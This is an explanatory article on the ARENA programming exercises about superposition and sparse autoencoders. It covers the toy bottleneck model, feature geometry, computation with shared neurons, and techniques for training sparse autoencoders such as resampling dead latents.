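# The ARENA exercises on superposition and sparse autoencoders

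## The exercise set and the toy model it starts from

The ARENA exercises on superposition and sparse autoencoders are programming exercises in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. Students build a very small network and train it to pass several quantities through a layer too narrow to hold them separately. They look at how the network has packed the quantities together, then train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to unpack them. Students can check whether the unpacking worked because they made up the quantities themselves, whereas researchers studying a large language model don't know in advance which quantities it represents.

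ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a machine-learning bootcamp in London for people who want to move into technical AI safety work. It lasts four to five weeks and takes around 30 participants, according to the organisers' *ARENA 9.0 call for applicants* (2026). The ninth run was scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026. Much of the curriculum goes back to two older courses, Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum and Redwood Research's Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (O'Rourke and McDougall, *ARENA 2.0*). Early in the course, participants mostly work through structured exercises in pairs. Superposition is an optional topic for those who have finished the core exercises on transformers (the architecture behind language models) and interpretability.

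Callum McDougall founded ARENA and wrote most of the core superposition exercises. He also spent about six months on the interpretability team at Anthropic, an AI company, and later did interpretability work at DeepMind. The toy model comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, an Anthropic paper with an accompanying Colab notebook (runnable code that opens in a web browser). In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall (2024) recalls that he made the earlier versions of the exercises more or less by deleting lines from that notebook for students to fill in, and that later versions moved further away from it. The sparse autoencoder exercises are based on Anthropic's 2023 follow-up paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*. The exercises on language models developed from a demo notebook by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind.

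### Versions of the set

Toy-model exercises probably existed before the sparse-autoencoder ones, though the evidence is thin. In a comment on the call for ARENA's second run, *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)* (2023), a reader said that a similar bootcamp they had taken left out superposition, and asked which day to join. This suggests ARENA already taught the subject.

The date of the autoencoder material is more certain. Callum McDougall posted it on 29 November 2023 in *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, where he described it as work for the upcoming ARENA 3.0, which the organisers had scheduled for January 2024. By late December the post listed seven groups of exercises, five on toy models and two on sparse autoencoders.

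In October 2024 McDougall expanded the material and split it in two. Set 1.3.1 kept the theory. Set 1.3.2, which is much larger, deals mostly with sparse autoencoders on real language models and opens with a shortened version of the toy-model part. McDougall recommends 1.3.2 to most people, and many of them will therefore meet the toy model only in its short form. The full treatment in 1.3.1 has six parts:

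1. superposition in a nonprivileged basis (the model described below);
2. correlated and anticorrelated features;
3. superposition in a privileged basis, where the hidden layer has neurons;
4. feature geometry;
5. sparse autoencoders in toy models;
6. bonus material, including a replication of a later Anthropic paper on superposition and double descent.

The numbering changed again in 2026. In February, McDougall announced a reorganisation that split the language-model material into a section on probing and representations and a section on circuits. The toy models now appear to come later in the chapter, since a third-party study guide, arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, lists them as 1.5.4. The account of the exercises below relies on McDougall's published descriptions, and the account of results relies on the papers.

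### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. It might be a curve or a floppy ear in a vision model, or a reference to a particular famous person in a language model. Elhage and colleagues admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to give, and they use a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The toy model avoids this difficulty because each feature is one coordinate of a made-up input.

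The exercises also use the paper's assumption that networks represent features as directions. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and value xᵢ, the layer's activations are the sum of xᵢWᵢ over all features. If there are no more features than dimensions, the directions can all be at right angles to each other, and each feature can be read off without picking up anything from the rest. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Some directions must then overlap, and an active feature causes a weaker, false signal, called interference, in features whose directions are close to its own.

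High-dimensional spaces make the overlap easier to tolerate. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and make a network hard to interpret neuron by neuron. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define superposition more strictly. The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder of a stated kind must also be able to recover each feature to within a stated error. The stricter definition is useful because a network can have polysemantic neurons without any superposition, if its feature directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes.

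How the toy model treats a feature depends on the feature's sparsity and importance. Sparsity, written S, is the probability that the feature is zero on a given input, so the probability that it is active is p = 1 − S. Most features of the natural world are sparse, since most patches of an image contain no dog's head and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. Importance, written I, is the weight given to the feature's error in training. In a reply to a reader under *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, McDougall describes importance as a stand-in for how much a feature reduces the loss when it is present, which means that a rare feature can still be important.

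### The bottleneck model

Elhage and colleagues generate inputs x with n coordinates. Each coordinate is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n coordinates into a hidden vector h with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the input:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and its i-th column is the direction Wᵢ of feature i. The model decodes with the transpose of W, so each feature has a single hidden direction, used for both encoding and decoding. The vector b is a bias, one adjustable constant per output. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The hidden layer has no such function, so nothing in the architecture distinguishes its axes from other directions, which is why the title of the first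 part of the exercises includes the phrase "nonprivileged basis".

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted by importance and summed over inputs and features:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Researchers still use this setup. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave each feature its own importance in many experiments. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same two equations but sets all importances equal, and studies how many features the model ends up representing.

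Without the ReLU, the network is linear and behaves quite differently. Drawing on earlier work on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues write the loss of a simplified linear version, with no bias, as roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum, called feature benefit, falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second, called interference, grows with every overlap between two feature directions, whether they point partly the same way or partly opposite ways. In a linear model, the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs the interference it adds. A well-trained linear model therefore keeps the m most important features, gives each a direction perpendicular to the rest and ignores the others, much as principal component analysis would. The sparsity of the data does not affect this solution.

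The ReLU makes a large difference even with two features in one dimension. Shi and colleagues report that as the features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of both, while the best linear decoder still recovers only half.

### Five features in two dimensions

The opening experiment of *Toy Models of Superposition* has five features of differing importance and a hidden layer of two dimensions, small enough to draw on paper as five arrows. Elhage and colleagues published the code for it in their notebook. They trained the model at several levels of sparsity:

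- With dense data, where every feature is always active, the model gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. The linear model would do the same.
- At 80% sparsity the four most important features form two antipodal pairs, each pair lying along one line with its two arrows pointing in opposite directions. The model drops the fifth feature.
- At 90% sparsity all five features are present, and their arrows form a pentagon.

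An antipodal pair is the simplest case of overlap that causes no error most of the time. Suppose feature A points right and feature B points left. If only A is active, at 0.7, the hidden value is 0.7 to the right. Before the ReLU, the output for A is 0.7 and the output for B is −0.7, which the ReLU changes to the correct value, zero. Errors occur only when both features are active, because they partly or wholly cancel in the hidden layer and no decoder can recover their original values.

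In the terms of *Emergent phases of superposition*, the antipodal pairs are a partial representation, because they represent more features than there are dimensions but leave one feature out. The pentagon is a full representation.

### The pentagon by hand

The pentagon can be checked with a pocket calculator. Take five arrows of length 1, spaced 72° apart, and set the bias to zero. The overlap of two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them: 0.309 for neighbours, and −0.809 for arrows that are not neighbours, which stand 144° apart. The output for any feature is the sum of its overlaps with all the active features (an arrow overlaps with itself by 1), with negative totals cut to zero. With each active feature at its maximum value of 1 and all importances equal, the results are these:

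| Active features | Output for features 1 to 5 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309 | 0.038 |
| 1 and 2 (adjacent) | 1.309, 1.309, 0, 0, 0 | 0.038 |
| 1 and 3 (not adjacent) | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, 0, 0 | 0.338 |

Code in arena-in-12-weeks prints the same errors for the single feature and for the non-adjacent pair.

When one feature is active, the model reconstructs it exactly but also gives its two neighbours small positive outputs. Without the ReLU, the two non-neighbours would each have an output of −0.809 and the error would be 0.3, about eight times as large. When two adjacent features are active, they reinforce each other and their outputs are somewhat too large, but the other three outputs are zero and the error is no larger than with one active feature. The model fails when two non-adjacent features are active. Both of their outputs shrink to 0.191, and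 the largest output, 0.618, belongs to feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive.

How much this failure matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is active with probability p = 0.1, always at the value 1, then 59% of inputs contain no active feature and 33% contain exactly one. Exactly two are active on 7.3% of inputs, and half of the possible pairs are adjacent, so the damaging case occurs on 3.6% of inputs. Averaged over all inputs, the pentagon's error is 0.028. Representing two features in perpendicular directions and dropping the other three would give about twice the error, 0.060, because the dropped features would never be reconstructed.

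At p = 1 the order reverses. The pentagon's five arrows add up to zero, so the hidden vector and the output are both zero and the error is 1. The perpendicular pair still gets two features right, for an error of 0.6. The overlaps between the arrows are the same in both cases, so the reversal comes only from how often features are active together. This calculation does not explain why the trained model moves from antipodal pairs to a pentagon, because at p = 0.1 two antipodal pairs with one feature dropped also have an error of 0.028. The change must depend on unequal importance, the spread of values between 0 and 1, and the bias, which the calculation leaves out.

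Elhage and colleagues make the same point algebraically. They sort the loss by the number of active features,

L = (1 − S)ⁿLₙ + … + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + SⁿL₀

where Lₖ is the part that comes from inputs with k active features. As S approaches 1, the terms with several active features shrink fastest, and L₁ and L₀ dominate. L₀ only penalises positive biases. In L₁, for a feature active at the value 1, the interference that feature i causes in feature j is Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². This is zero whenever the overlap plus the bias is zero or less, so the pentagon's overlaps of −0.809 are free and only the 0.309 overlaps between neighbours cost anything.

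A bias of −0.309 also removes the two echoes. It lowers the active feature's output from 1 to 0.691, but the error still falls by half, to 0.019. Longer arrows can restore the output to 1. If every arrow has length 1.203 and the bias is −0.447, the model reconstructs a single feature with value 1 perfectly and outputs 0 for all the others.

This makes the reconstruction of smaller values less accurate. A feature at 0.5 is now reconstructed as 0.276, and one at 0.25 as zero. The error for non-adjacent pairs also rises, from 0.338 to 0.44, because both active features drop to zero while the inactive one between them is still reconstructed as 0.447. Real training has to reduce error across the whole range of values and on the occasional pair, and the pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained have only a slight negative bias, with larger weights to compensate.

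## How sparsity, importance, correlation and neurons change what is learned

Sparsity and importance act together in the five-feature model, so it is hard to tell which of them determines what happens to a feature. To separate their effects, Elhage and colleagues used a smaller model with two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the importance of the second, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10, and varied the probability that a feature is active from 1.0 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

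They plotted the results as a phase diagram, like those physicists use to show when water is ice, liquid or steam. In one of its three regions, the model drops the extra feature. In another, it drops the first feature and gives the extra one the whole dimension. In the third, it stores both as an antipodal pair. The boundaries between the regions look sharp.

### Where the boundaries lie

If the bias stays at zero, we can calculate the approximate boundaries. The square of an active feature's value averages 1/3, so dropping a feature adds its importance times p/3 to the expected loss.

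The antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Suppose the values are 0.7 and 0.4. The hidden value is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each output is wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller of two such values is 1/6.

| Solution | Weights | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | (1, 0) | Ip/3 |
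| Drop the first feature | (0, 1) | p/3 |
| Antipodal pair | (1, −1) | p²(1 + I)/6 |

Storing both features in one dimension is better than dropping the extra feature when p is below 2I/(1 + I), and better than dropping the first when p is below 2/(1 + I). If the extra feature is a tenth as important as the first, the limit is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The model then does better to store both features if each is active on fewer than about 18% of inputs, and to drop the extra one on denser data. When I is 10, the limit is again about 0.18, but on denser data the model does better to drop the first feature.

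With three features in two dimensions, the extra feature can share a dimension with one of the others, giving a loss of p²(1 + I)/6, or the other two can share and leave the extra one alone, giving a loss of p²/3. The second arrangement has the lower loss when I exceeds 1, so the two least important features share. The larger models follow the same pattern. When Elhage and colleagues trained 20 features of declining importance in five dimensions, superposition began among the less important features and reached the most important ones only as the data became sparser.

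The table omits a solution found by Tom McGrath of DeepMind. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, he reports solving the two-feature model exactly, without biases. On dense data with two important features, both weights settle near 1/√2 with the same sign. Each output is then the average of the two inputs, and McGrath calls the features "confused". If both features are always active and equally important, the loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for any solution in the table. At equal importance, this solution has a lower loss than the antipodal pair when p is above 4/7.

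However, the advantage over dropping a feature depends partly on the model having no bias. A model with a bias can output the constant 1/2 for a dropped feature, which also reduces the loss to 1/12 on fully dense data.

McGrath also reproduced the phase diagrams, as did Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research, working from a description in an early draft rather than from Anthropic's code. Sachan found that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. His Redwood colleagues, Scherlis and others, later analysed a related quadratic model in which the best allocation can be worked out. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, features of middling importance share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, large values, and sparse features tend to have high kurtosis. Below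 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

The change is less abrupt in large models. *Emergent phases of superposition* describes models with 10,000 identical features, about 50 of them active on each input. In narrow models the features still split into two groups, one represented by directions of appreciable length and the other by directions of almost zero length. As the hidden layer widens, the first group grows continuously until it includes every feature.

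The width at which this happens grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000, that is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Below this width, extra dimensions reduce the loss slowly, and above it the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) had described two regimes in models with 10,240 features. In strong superposition the model represents every feature, and in weak superposition it represents about as many features as it has dimensions. The partial representation in the narrow models lies between the two.

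### Features that occur together

So far every feature has switched on independently of the others, but real features are correlated. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same photographs, while a passage of text about one subject is unlikely to be about most others. The second part of the exercises deals with these correlations.

Elhage and colleagues generate a correlated set of features by using a single random draw to make them either all zero or all active. The values of the active features remain independent. In an anticorrelated set, all features are zero with probability S, and otherwise exactly one randomly chosen feature is active.

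The loss for two equally important features in one dimension, with the bias at zero, shows why correlation matters. Storing the features as an antipodal pair gives a loss of p²/3 if they are independent and zero if they are never active together. If they are always active together, they interfere every time they are active, and the loss rises to p/3, the same as dropping one of them. In that case, storing their average gives a loss of only p/12, however sparse they are.

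Elhage and colleagues describe an order of preferences in the trained models. Correlated features go in perpendicular directions if there is room. If there isn't, they go side by side, so that each adds to the other's output instead of subtracting from it. If that still takes too much space, the model merges them into their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and loses the difference between them. Anticorrelated features tend to end up opposite each other.

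One experiment, with six features in three correlated pairs and two hidden dimensions, shows the merging in stages. On very sparse data, the features form a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the data become denser, the two features in each pair move closer together, and eventually the solution is the same as principal component analysis. In a larger model with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set are nearly perpendicular even though the model as a whole is in superposition. Researchers might therefore be able to study a network on a narrow range of inputs as if it had no superposition, but Elhage and colleagues think this would be too weak for safety claims, which have to hold on all inputs.

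Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that the 2022 experiments showed only part of what correlation does. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on text from Wikipedia. Each of the 10,000 input features records whether a particular word appears in a chunk of text, so the correlations come from real text and the features are still known.

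In these models, interference is often useful. "December" and "Christmas" occur together, and if their directions overlap, the presence of one helps the model reconstruct the other. The twelve months form a circle, and words with related meanings form clusters. Researchers have found both arrangements in language models, and neither looks much like a pentagon or an antipodal pair.

The arrangement depends on how tight the bottleneck is. With 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle, the model learned a circle in fewer than six dimensions and antipodal pairs in six to ten. In the text models, the clusters were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but came back when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the total squared length of the feature directions. Keeping features apart and filtering out the interference requires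 a squared length of about 1 for every feature, whereas projecting onto the main patterns of correlation requires a total of only m, the number of dimensions.

They also suggest why pairs merged in the 2022 work. In that data, every principal component carried a substantial share of the variance, so leaving any out made the members of a pair indistinguishable. In text, a few components carry much of the variance.

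### Fractions of a dimension

If all features are independent, equally sparse and equally important, none is an obvious candidate for dropping, and what remains to be seen is how tightly the model packs them. Elhage and colleagues measure this with

D* = m/‖W‖²

where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, so ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries in W. It is also the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. A represented feature has a length near 1 and a dropped one a length near 0, so ‖W‖² roughly counts the represented features and D* is the number of dimensions available to each.

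"Toy Models of Superposition" describes models with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, trained at many levels of sparsity. As the data became sparser, D* stayed at 1 for a while and then at 1/2 over a wide range, instead of falling smoothly as more features fitted in. In the range where D* stayed at 1/2, the features were arranged in antipodal pairs.

An average can hide differences between features, so they defined a second quantity, the dimensionality of a single feature:

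Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖²/Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. In an antipodal pair of unit-length features, the overlaps are 1 and −1 and their squares add up to 2, so each feature has half a dimension. In a regular pentagon, the squares are 1 for the feature itself, 0.095 for each neighbour and 0.655 for each of the other two. They add up to 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension.

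When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of every feature, the points clustered at a few fractions:

- 3/4, for features arranged as a tetrahedron
- 2/3, for a triangle
- 1/2, for an antipodal pair
- 2/5, for a pentagon
- 3/8, for a square antiprism (two squares, one twisted relative to the other)
- 0, for features the model had dropped

The 30-dimensional space splits into small subspaces at right angles to each other, each holding one of these shapes. A feature can interfere only with others in its own subspace, which limits how many can interfere at once.

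They also noticed that the dimensionalities add up to about m when the packing is efficient. For example, the five features in a pentagon each have dimensionality 2/5, for a total of two. Fred Zhang, then a PhD student at Berkeley, pointed out in another comment on the paper that for well-spread directions, dimensionality is nearly the same as the leverage score from linear algebra. Leverage scores always sum to the rank of the matrix. Shi and colleagues show that dimensionality is identical to the "capacity" in Redwood's model, and Scherlis and colleagues had already proved that total capacity can never exceed m.

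Unequal features distort the shapes. Elhage and colleagues started with a pentagon of five equal features, each active on 5% of inputs, and changed how often one of them was active. The other four moved away from it when it was active more often and closer to it when it was active less often. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon changed into two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature at zero.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues write that the structure seems "too elegant to be true" and may be partly specific to their toy model. They are more confident that superposition generalises than that the geometry does. The geometry also changes with the training objective. According to Shi and colleagues, Redwood's quadratic model tends towards one large block of overlapping features, while the ReLU model forms many small shapes.

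The shapes are well established within the toy model. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the plot of feature dimensionality and found the results surprisingly easy to replicate. *Code Companion*, a notebook another programmer finished in 2024, recreates every plot in the paper by Elhage and colleagues.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives a closed formula for the loss. It shows that with two hidden dimensions, regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero, and that these points shape the course of training. This fits a 2022 observation that features jump from one dimensionality to another during training, with a small, sudden drop in the loss each time.

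The bonus exercise on double descent applies the same measure to training examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the bottleneck model on limited datasets. They found that it arranges individual examples in a polygon when there are few of them, and features in a pentagon when there are many. At dataset sizes in between, the error on new data rises before it falls, a pattern called double descent.

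### A hidden layer with neurons

In the bottleneck model, the output for a given input depends only on WᵀW and the bias. Rotating every feature direction by the same amount changes neither. The first hidden coordinate therefore has no special meaning, since an equally good model could have any other direction in its place.

Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer changes this:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

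The ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change which values it cuts off and what the network computes. The axes now matter, which makes them a privileged basis, and we can call the coordinates neurons and ask what each responds to. We can also read W directly as a table of which features feed which neurons.

Elhage and colleagues trained this model with ten features and five neurons, making each feature three quarters as important as the one before. Because such small models often get stuck in poor solutions, they trained 1,000 models at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. On dense data, each neuron represents a single feature. As the data become sparser, some neurons represent two features, then more of them do, and then neurons represent several each. At intermediate levels of sparsity, a model can contain both neurons that represent one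 feature and neurons that represent more.

In *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, Marius Hobbhahn replicated this result and the basic bottleneck results. He warns that the bottleneck model's results look significantly different if the bias doesn't start at zero.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the model. Its task is to copy the input, and a ReLU in the hidden layer doesn't help with copying. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes it positive, which keeps the neurons above zero, where a ReLU does nothing. If there is no bias but there are enough features, the model imitates a bias by averaging over many features. Hobbhahn saw something similar in a more conventional two-layer network, whose biases shifted most of the hidden values into the positive range. Results from this model are therefore weak evidence about neurons that a network needs for calculation.

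### Computing with shared neurons

To give the hidden ReLU a job, Elhage and colleagues changed the task from copying each feature to finding its absolute value. Features now range from −1 to 1, and the identity

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

gives an obvious solution with two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. The layers into and out of the neurons have separate weights. A network with three features and six neurons learns exactly this solution.

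The obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 of the 100 features. On dense data, each neuron is used for a single feature. When the data is sparse, neurons are used for several features each, and the network approximates the absolute values of more features than it has neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tend to be used for one feature each, while others become heavily mixed. Many mixed neurons have a large weight for one main feature and small weights for some secondary ones. Language models contain similar neurons, which look easy to interpret from their strongest activations but much harder from their weaker ones.

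Elhage and colleagues traced how features share a pair of neurons in one such network, a pattern they call asymmetric superposition. Suppose a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and contributes to A's output with weight ½ and to B's output with weight 2. If B alone is active, at −1, the neuron's value is ½. B's output is 1, which is correct, and A's output is only ¼ too high. If A alone is active, at 1, the neuron's value is 2. A's output is correct, but B's is 4 when it should be zero.

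All the serious interference now runs from A to B. A second neuron deals with it by responding to positive values of A and pushing B's output far below zero, so that the final ReLU sets it to zero. This can also erase B's output when both features are active, but that is rare with sparse data.

This experiment shows that sharing occurs, but it doesn't measure how much sharing helps. Changing the sparsity changes the task, so the losses at different levels aren't comparable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) also objects that the computation in earlier toy set-ups is largely trivial, and that when the hidden layer is narrower than the input, it is hard to distinguish computation in superposition from other ways of compressing a computation.

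Theorists have since shown that a network can, in principle, compute many more features than it has neurons by sharing neurons among them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a one-layer network that computes the logical AND of every pair of m features with at most about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. But *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) finds that a layer can store exponentially more features than it can compute. In that paper's setting, a network that must be able to compute any chosen list of n ANDs needs at least on the order of √n neurons.

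Designed weights are not evidence that training finds similar ones, and the trained examples have been contentious. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a network that appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs with 50 neurons. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side connection that unintentionally mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others. The network was reducing its loss by fitting this mixing. Without it, the network did no better than the simple strategy. Even a network that had already learned to beat that strategy fell back to it after further training on targets without the mixing.

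In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the side connection and changed the loss. Under squared error, the network still learned half the features and ignored the others. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes far more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature activates five to seven neurons, and ten to twelve features share each neuron. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

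This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but it's unclear why the 50-neuron network needs a special loss when the absolute-value model shares its neurons under ordinary squared error. One possible reason is that only the absolute-value model has a ReLU on its output to remove negative interference, though neither paper tests this.

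## Training sparse autoencoders on the toy model and reviving dead latents

The next exercises train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the two-dimensional hidden activations h of the trained bottleneck model. The SAE receives neither the original inputs nor the matrix W, so it has to find the five feature directions from these activations alone. All features have equal importance here, so the arrows representing them should be about equally long.

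An SAE has one hidden layer, whose units are latents. Each latent has an encoder direction, which detects a feature, and a decoder direction, which adds the feature back into the reconstruction. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use this form:

z = ReLU(U(h − c) + a)

ĥ = Vz + c

The rows of U are the encoder directions and the columns of V are the decoder directions. The vector a gives each latent its own bias. The vector c absorbs any constant offset in the data, which is small here because the arrows of a regular pentagon add up to zero.

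The encoder has the same form as the toy model's output layer, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), which already reads five features out of two dimensions. So a reasonable solution exists, and the difficulty is finding it without knowing the inputs.

Training minimises the average over the data of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ|zᵢ|

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation and is weighted by λ. Bricken and colleagues keep every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the decoder directions.

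When decoder directions have length 1, a single latent that points straight along a vector rebuilds it with the least total activation. If only feature 1 is active, at the value 1, a latent along its arrow needs an activation of 1. Two latents along the neighbouring arrows, each 72° away, would need 1.618 each, or 3.24 in total. The penalty therefore favours directions along which many data points lie, and when features are sparse, most non-zero points lie on one of the five arrows.

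The penalty also makes the reconstruction too small, which researchers call shrinkage. When a single latent with activation z points in the same direction as a feature with value v, (v − z)² + λz is lowest at z = v − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the feature by λ/2.

### How a latent dies

Suppose one arrow of the pentagon points straight up, and a latent has encoder direction (0, 1) and bias −2, with c at zero. The projection of h onto the encoder direction is

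x₁ + 0.309(x₂ + x₅) − 0.809(x₃ + x₄)

Since every input lies between 0 and 1, this is at most 1.618. The latent's value before the ReLU never rises above −0.382, so its output is always zero.

The ReLU is flat below zero, so a dead latent's encoder direction and bias get no gradient. Its decoder direction gets none either, because that gradient is proportional to the latent's activation. More training on the same data therefore doesn't revive the latent, and an SAE with only five latents is left with too few working ones to give each feature its own.

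The L1 penalty helps cause dead latents because it pushes a latent's bias down whenever the latent is active. One large step can then stop the latent from activating on any of the data. Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead latents depends on the optimiser, and that high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training all increase it.

A constant offset in the data can also cause dead latents. If we add (0, −3) to every h, even an upward-pointing latent with zero bias stays inactive until c adjusts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links such offsets to dead latents, partly using synthetic data with 100 known features in 50 dimensions. Bricken and colleagues initialize c to the geometric median of the data, which removes most of the offset from the start.

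### Resampling, step by step

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. Training took a million steps, with 8,192 activation vectors in each. Their resampling procedure has six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. That is about 102 million vectors, so a latent that is merely rare has usually had a chance to fire. All four dates fall in the first tenth of training, which leaves the new latents plenty of time to settle.
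2. Compute the loss on a random 819,200 inputs, to find out where the SAE does badly.
3. Give each of these inputs a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to come up.
4. For each dead latent, draw an input with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder direction. The latent now points towards something the SAE reconstructs poorly.
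5. Point the encoder in the same direction, with a fifth of the average encoder length among live latents, and set the latent's bias to zero. The new latent then fires only weakly, on inputs like the one that seeded it, and disturbs the rest of the network little.
6. Reset the state of the optimiser, Adam, for every changed weight and bias. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and the old averages belong to weights that no longer exist.

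This works very well in the toy model. Suppose four latents have found features 1 to 4 and the fifth is dead. Inputs with feature 5 alone are then among the worst reconstructed. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, four out of five non-zero inputs contain exactly one feature, so the draw will often return a vector exactly along feature 5's direction. If the live encoder directions have length 1, the new latent's response is 0.2 to feature 5 at full strength and 0.06 to the neighbouring features, so training only has to increase its response to feature 5.

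An activation in a language model is the sum of many features, so the vector that seeds a new latent is a mixture of them, and the latent must change much more during training than in the toy model.

The SAE exercises on toy models end with resampling on the five-feature model. Students train several instances of the SAE at once, and each one eventually represents all five features.

On the language model, Bricken and colleagues found that their procedure did better than either not resampling or giving dead latents new random weights. It still caused sudden spikes in the loss, and training diverged if they resampled too often. They describe much of the support for their training choices as anecdotal, but their resampling procedure has some independent evidence behind it. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* compares the two kinds of reset on SAEs with about 131,000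 latents and finds random weights significantly worse. It ranks resampling second in importance only to the number of latents. It also adds the precaution of cutting the learning rate to a tenth after each resampling and raising it again over 1,000 steps.

### What replaced resampling

Anthropic stopped resampling within a year. Its *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training under a new method. The method initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and raises the L1 penalty from zero to its full weight over the first 5% of training.

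That low figure did not hold for much larger SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the recipe to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) added a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which gives them a gradient towards their firing threshold. In the example above, this would gradually raise the bias of −2 until the latent fired again. It also sets the biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start of training.

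A more common remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. If e = h − ĥ is that error and ê is the dead latents' estimate of it, training adds a term proportional to ‖e − ê‖². *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) computes ê from the dead latents with the highest scores, using their values before the cut-off sets them to zero, so that a gradient reaches them. The auxiliary loss changes a latent's weights a little at each step, whereas resampling replaces them all at once.

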